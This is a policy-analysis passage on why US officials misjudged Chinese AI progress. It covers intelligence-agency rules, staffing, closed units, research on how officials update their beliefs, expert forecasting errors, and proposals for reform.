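Officials deciding about chips and distillation needed to know how much compute Moonshot had used, where that compute was, and how many of K3's abilities came from Fable. CAISI can't find that out by scoring K3 on hacking problems, however quickly it does so. Anthropic has records of who used its models, Nvidia and its customers know where many of the chips went, and the intelligence agencies may have more information. The government could have asked CAISI to examine some of this material and publish a judgement with a margin of error, as it does for benchmark scores. Instead,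 the public learned the size of the gap from a joint technical report and was told its causes in a social media post.

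## Why officials' beliefs lag behind experts', and what has been tried

Nobody in the American government had the job of combining what different companies and agencies knew about K3 and publishing a judgement. Some of the obstacles are rules that agencies adopted for good reasons, and others are habits. Most public evidence about these obstacles comes from people who want to reform the agencies, and outsiders can't see classified work that might contradict it.

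### Talking to American companies

An American AI company is a "US person" under Executive Order 12333, which governs American intelligence work. Intelligence agencies may collect information about US persons only within strict limits, which date from 1970s congressional investigations of illegal spying. This is probably one reason they treat an analyst's call to an American engineer as intelligence collection, which needs approval. The Cipher Brief argues that such strictness made sense when companies had little to teach analysts, but no longer does.

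The limits also make it hard to estimate a capability gap, because the agencies mainly study the foreign side of it. The Special Competitive Studies Project's (SCSP) *Intelligence in An Age of Data-Driven Competition* (2022) recommends giving the agencies the authority and guidelines to make comparisons that involve American companies. SCSP is a think tank chaired by Eric Schmidt.

Rules on contact with AI companies explain less of the lag in officials' beliefs about DeepSeek than about Moonshot's K3. Analysts could read DeepSeek's V3 report without permission, but much of the evidence on whether Moonshot distilled Fable is in Anthropic's logs, and analysts can get it only by asking Anthropic.

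### Open sources and Chinese-language material

SCSP repeats an old estimate that more than 80% of the information the government needs for intelligence and foreign policy is free or for sale. The figure is hard to check, but it is believable for AI, where labs publish papers and release models. Yet SCSP found that the agencies' collection and use of such material had declined over successive reorganisations of the office responsible. Some analysts couldn't easily use the internet at work because their agencies feared that searches would reveal what the government was interested in. SCSP thinks this fear is exaggerated, since think tanks and companies now search for the same things.

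From the 1940s until the end of 2013, the government also published translations of foreign media, which American academics used to study closed countries. It stopped because of the cost, possible copyright problems and the availability of other sources. Universities and newsletters have since done some of the translation. One newsletter translated Liang Wenfeng's July 2024 interview that November, so an official who relied on the newsletter would have learned of his complaint about the chip ban four months late.

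The language barrier makes it harder to judge what Beijing wants, as the argument over the Politburo's phrase for general AI showed. It is less of a problem for technical evidence, because DeepSeek wrote its main reports in English. Some Chinese websites have also become harder to use from abroad because they require a Chinese phone number or an official identity number.

Calls for the government to make better use of open sources date back to at least 1969, when an article in the CIA's own journal made one. The presidential commission on the Iraq failure made another in 2005. In Stanford HAI's *The Moment of Reckoning* (2021), Amy Zegart proposed a new agency for open-source intelligence, and SCSP did the same in 2022. After half a century of such proposals, leaders have probably heard of the problem. The obstacle is more likely that agencies compete for a president's attention, and secrets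 help them do that more than a summary of a public paper, which looks like something the president's own staff could have written.

### Staff and clearances

Experience training large models helps in judging a paper like DeepSeek's. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told a House committee in April 2025 that the people who build and test the most capable models are often in their twenties and almost entirely outside government. Fist (2025) also pointed out that the median age of federal scientists and engineers is over 45, compared with 25 on the Manhattan Project and 28 on the Apollo programme. This point is less convincing, because it compares all federal scientists and engineers with the staff of two famous projects. Relevant experience doesn't guarantee accurate judgments either, since many of the CIA analysts who misjudged the Soviet bomb had come from the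 Manhattan Project.

Pay is one reason for the shortage. In 2022 the most senior civil servants earned at most $226,300. By then, some AI researchers had been earning over $1 million for several years, even at a non-profit. A senior government data officer told SCSP that the government can attract proven AI specialists but should expect them to leave after three or four years.

The clearance system also keeps out people who know China well. According to SCSP, the agencies have been unable to clear some qualified applicants who had spent a long time there, because investigators couldn't tell who posed a risk. Investigators then have an incentive to refuse, since they may face an inquiry if they clear a spy but suffer no consequences for rejecting loyal applicants. If one such applicant in 500 were a spy (an invented figure), rejecting all 500 would turn away 499 loyal Americans.

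Governments can create jobs for technical staff and still fail to fill them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). However, that office doesn't assess foreign AI, and its vacancies could be due to either low priority or a lack of candidates.

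Emily Harding argues in CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* that employing permanent experts on every new technology would be wasteful, and that intelligence agencies should borrow specialists for short periods instead. This would suit AI, where knowledge goes out of date within months, but only if agencies could give specialists a security clearance quickly or consult them without one.

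### What the agencies choose to watch

Zegart wrote in 2021 that the agencies had become "hardwired to fight terrorism" after the attacks of September 2001. SCSP adds that the United States had led the world in science since 1945 and so had less reason to watch other countries' research. Neither can show how much effort the agencies put into tracking foreign AI, because that is secret.

The agencies now watch Chinese AI more closely, as their September 2026 advisory on six companies showed. But several of those companies were famous by then, and it is much easier to watch a lab that has already alarmed investors than to identify the next one that will.

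### Closed units and departing staff

An organisation learns from a bad estimate only if somebody remembers who made it and why. In 2025 the Trump administration closed or changed several units that did long-range work:

| Unit | Its work | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Net Assessment (Pentagon) | Comparing American military strength with rivals', often decades ahead | The defense secretary ordered its closure in March, then restored it in reduced form by October |
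| Strategic Futures Group (intelligence director's office) | Writing a report on global trends every four years | Closed in August |
| External Research Council (intelligence director's office) | Senior advice to the analysts who write joint estimates | Closed in August |
| IARPA (intelligence director's office) | Paying for advanced research | Ordered to work on near-term problems |

The Office of Net Assessment had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025). The author, who used to work there, credits the office with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. On 13 March 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that reassigned the staff and cancelled related contracts. Breaking Defense obtained the memo (*Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists*, 2025). The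 Pentagon said it would rebuild the office to match the department's priorities (Bertuca, *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, 2025).

The Pentagon restored its Office of Net Assessment at a lower level, according to the headline of a Washington Post article by Lamothe, Robertson and Nakashima (2025), *Hegseth restores, downgrades Pentagon Office of Net Assessment*. In August 2026, a Department of Defense (2026) list of key officials still had Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". The head of the smaller office may no longer count as a key official, or the list may be out of date.

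Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, closed the Strategic Futures Group. In a fact sheet, her office, ODNI, accused the group of pushing a partisan agenda and said the draft of its 2025 report broke professional standards. According to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*, former officials told The New York Times that she closed the group because the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. It is hard to judge between the two accounts without reading the draft.

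All four units still existed when R1 surprised Washington in January 2025, so the closures don't explain the surprise. The closures probably matter more for longer-term questions, such as how much compute China will have in 2035.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had also lost more than 500 staff, nearly 30% of its workforce, by August 2025, and it planned to shrink by nearly half. In June 2026 an acting director removed about 50 more people within a week (DiMolfetta 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). Jay Clayton, who was running the office by October, was at least its third head in 14 months. Some of the cuts may have removed real duplication, as Gabbard said, but a new director can't ask staff why they held a view two years ago if they have all left.

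### Whether officials change their minds when told

Better contacts and more staff would help only if officials changed their minds once the evidence reached them. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested this in two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). In the first, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they saw the results. In the second, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

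This is encouraging, but hearing the evidence did not change what most of the mayors did. The advice was also very easy to follow, because reminder letters are cheap, nobody was hiding the evidence, and few mayors had publicly opposed such letters.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville found two biases among policymakers at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. The policymakers paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was, and they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than bad news. An official with the first bias might trust a score from 41 hacking tasks as much as one from 16 benchmarks.

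The second bias can do more damage, because it accumulates. Return to the invented official who thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival lab is near the frontier, which is odds of 0.25. Suppose a worrying paper should multiply the odds by six, and a reassuring test result should then divide them by six. The two cancel out, and the official should end at 20% again. But suppose the official gives the worrying paper only half its proper weight, multiplying by √6, or about 2.4, while giving the reassuring result full weight:

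0.25 × 2.4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.10, or about 9%

After seeing evidence that was balanced overall, the official is half as worried as before. Officials who want money for a programme may welcome alarming news, and the same bias would then raise their estimate. Air Force intelligence may have reasoned this way about Soviet missiles.

More evidence doesn't always correct officials' beliefs. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, whose existing attitudes biased how they interpreted information. Giving them more evidence strengthened the influence of those attitudes, although the researchers had expected it to overcome the bias.

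Security officials also tend to be overconfident. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO members and partner countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true less than 60% of the time. About two minutes of training improved their judgement.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment of this kind on officials' beliefs about foreign AI. The Danish result probably carries over better than the Brazilian one, because many officials have already taken sides on export controls. Friedman tested officials, but on questions with known answers. An official who hears that Huawei will make 200,000 chips, and later that it will make a few million, can't look up which forecast is right.

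The connection-speed limit in the 2022 chip rules is the closest American counterpart to the tax letters, because it was a specific mistake with a simple correction. Regulators reportedly spotted it quickly but still took a year to fix it, so officials can be slow to act even when they learn quickly.

### When the experts are wrong too

Bringing officials' beliefs closer to experts' is only useful if the experts are right, and their record on AI is mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. AI models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

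A single event is weak evidence, but later forecasts show the same pattern. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most people, had predicted a best score of 32% at the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The best score reached 94% that September.

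A financial interest is a reason to check someone's argument, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right. Company leaders had the clearest such interest in optimism, yet an official who ignored them for that reason would probably have made worse forecasts. Nvidia's estimate of Huawei's chip output was also more accurate than the Commerce Department's.

These forecasts were about AI in general, not China specifically. People who underestimate progress in both countries equally may still judge the gap between them correctly, but they will be wrong about when a Chinese lab will reach a dangerous level of skill. For anyone defending a network, that timing matters more than the gap.

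Asking more experts doesn't help much if they all make the same mistake. If n experts' errors are equally large and each pair has the same correlation,

typical error of the average = one expert's typical error × √(correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ n)

Suppose experts' estimates of the capability gap are typically wrong by six months. If ten experts' errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about 1.9 months. If the experts have similar training and read the same papers, the correlation between their errors might be 0.8, and the average is then typically wrong by about 5.4 months. The average from just two experts whose errors are unrelated would typically be wrong by about 4.2 months.

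An official in 1983 could have asked ten specialists in expert systems about Japan and learned little more than from asking Feigenbaum alone. People who want to reform intelligence can have the same blind spots. Schmidt chaired SCSP when it proposed better intelligence on Chinese technology, and two years later he still thought the United States was two or three years ahead.

### What reformers have proposed

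The main proposals address different causes, and by early December 2026 the government had put few of them fully into practice:

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-economic intelligence centre (SCSP, 2022) | Military priorities, and information scattered among departments | No sign that the government has created it, though a smaller office existed by early 2025 |
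| Standing team to analyse foreign models and chips (Fist, April 2025) | Too few technical staff | CAISI does part of the work |
| AI futures committee at the Pentagon (Congress, December 2025) | Senior officials who don't plan for advanced AI | Due by April 2026, with a report due in January 2027 |
| Policy devil's advocate (Langan Riekhof and Lin, May 2026) | Assumptions that nobody questions | No sign of adoption |
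| Reviews of policymakers as well as analysts (Langan Riekhof and Lin, May 2026) | Leaders who ignore warnings | No sign of adoption |

SCSP wanted its centre to combine the Commerce Department's industry data with secret intelligence and company expertise. Its analysts would map rivals' companies, technologies and supply chains. They would train for a few months, as investment bankers do, and could leave for industry and return without harming their careers. The Cipher Brief renewed the call after R1 and suggested building on ODNI's new office for economic security and emerging technology. Gabbard's fact sheet on her cuts doesn't mention that office.

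Such a centre might have noticed in 2025 that the Commerce Department and the White House were using estimates of Huawei's output that differed at least tenfold. But working in one place can also lead everyone to make the same mistake. In 1960 the Army and the Navy estimated Soviet missile numbers better than the majority did, and a single centre might have removed their estimates.

The team Fist proposed would predict the abilities of unreleased models from research papers and other clues, interpret the specifications of foreign chips, and combine what the intelligence agencies and American developers knew. It would also forecast threats from hacking and biology, and advise on the technical limits in export controls. He suggested housing it in NIST, perhaps in the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department soon renamed CAISI.

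CAISI's tests are the clearest sign that any of these remedies has worked, since officials no longer have to rely on a Chinese lab's own account of its model. But its published assessments describe models that are already out. The harder part of Fist's proposal was to predict what a lab would probably release next, and CAISI hasn't published forecasts like that. A team making such forecasts for officials in November 2024 could have used the R1-Lite preview to warn them about R1.

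The Pentagon committee comes from section 1535 of the annual defence act, which requires it to meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). The committee's members are senior defence officials, who must forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are likely to achieve, and plan for systems as advanced as AGI, according to Lawfare. Most of the other proposals would improve what analysts tell officials, but this one makes officials do some of the forecasting. That could improve their models of the field if they don't leave the work to their staff.

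It isn't clear from public sources whether the committee has met. A quarterly schedule is slow for this subject, since only two months passed between the R1-Lite preview and R1. In June 2026, a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have given the Pentagon's AI chief the added responsibility of preparing the department for AGI. By late November, the chief's office had become the Super Intelligence Office. Experts were asking it to publish the kind of information its predecessor had published, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

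President Trump has made a larger change, which the reformers had not proposed. In October he put Clayton, the intelligence director, in charge of White House AI policy as well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Clayton and three other officials lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The force has no legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and it adopted its charter only in mid-October.

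This makes it much easier for an analyst's warning to reach the person who shapes policy, because both work for the same man. It also makes it harder for analysts to tell him that his policy depends on a mistake, a danger Rovner calls excessive harmony.

### Devil's advocates and reviews of leaders

Langan Riekhof and Lin want to give policymakers an official devil's advocate to protect against that kind of agreement. Intelligence agencies in the United States and Israel have long had contrarian units, but these challenge analysts. The proposed unit would make decision-makers consider events that seem unlikely and, at a minimum, prepare contingency plans for them.

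Israel's experience is discouraging because its leaders didn't act before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, despite several warning signs. Its contrarian unit had issued four warnings that Hamas was preparing for a confrontation, according to CSIS. Israel also had a copy of Hamas's attack plan, and an analyst had noticed that a Hamas training exercise matched it.

People may ignore such units partly because an adviser whose job is to object will do so whether or not the danger is real. By Bayes' rule, the objection itself is therefore not evidence either way. The adviser's arguments and facts can be evidence, but busy leaders may stop listening before hearing them. A devil's advocate is probably more useful for getting plans written than for changing anyone's estimate.

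Langan Riekhof and Lin also propose asking scientists and engineers to work under a rival's constraints, in laboratory experiments if possible. Before R1, officials didn't know how far good software can make up for slow connections between chips, and an experiment like this could have measured it. The government could have given a few dozen engineers some Nvidia chips, slowed the connections to match the H800's, and measured how much training speed the engineers could recover. The test would have been far smaller than DeepSeek's $5.6 million run. This approach works only if the engineers are good enough and don't assume that the rival will do what Americans would.

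Their last proposal is to review policymakers as well as analysts. After a surprise, reviewers would ask why leaders didn't heed the warnings, why they had no contingency plans and what harm their inaction did. Langan Riekhof and Lin argue that the usual focus on failures of warning lets policymakers avoid blame. Langan Riekhof has personal reasons to think so, since she spent 33 years in intelligence and directed the Strategic Futures Group, according to International Business Times, and Gabbard dismissed her in 2025. But Betts reached a similar conclusion in 1978. Reviewers of the H200 decision, for example, could ask which officials accepted the estimate of a few million Huawei chips, what evidence they had seen, and whether anyone showed them the Commerce Department's figure.

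Leaders have little reason to order reviews of themselves, so Congress would probably have to order them. The House committee could have done so when it investigated DeepSeek, but did not.
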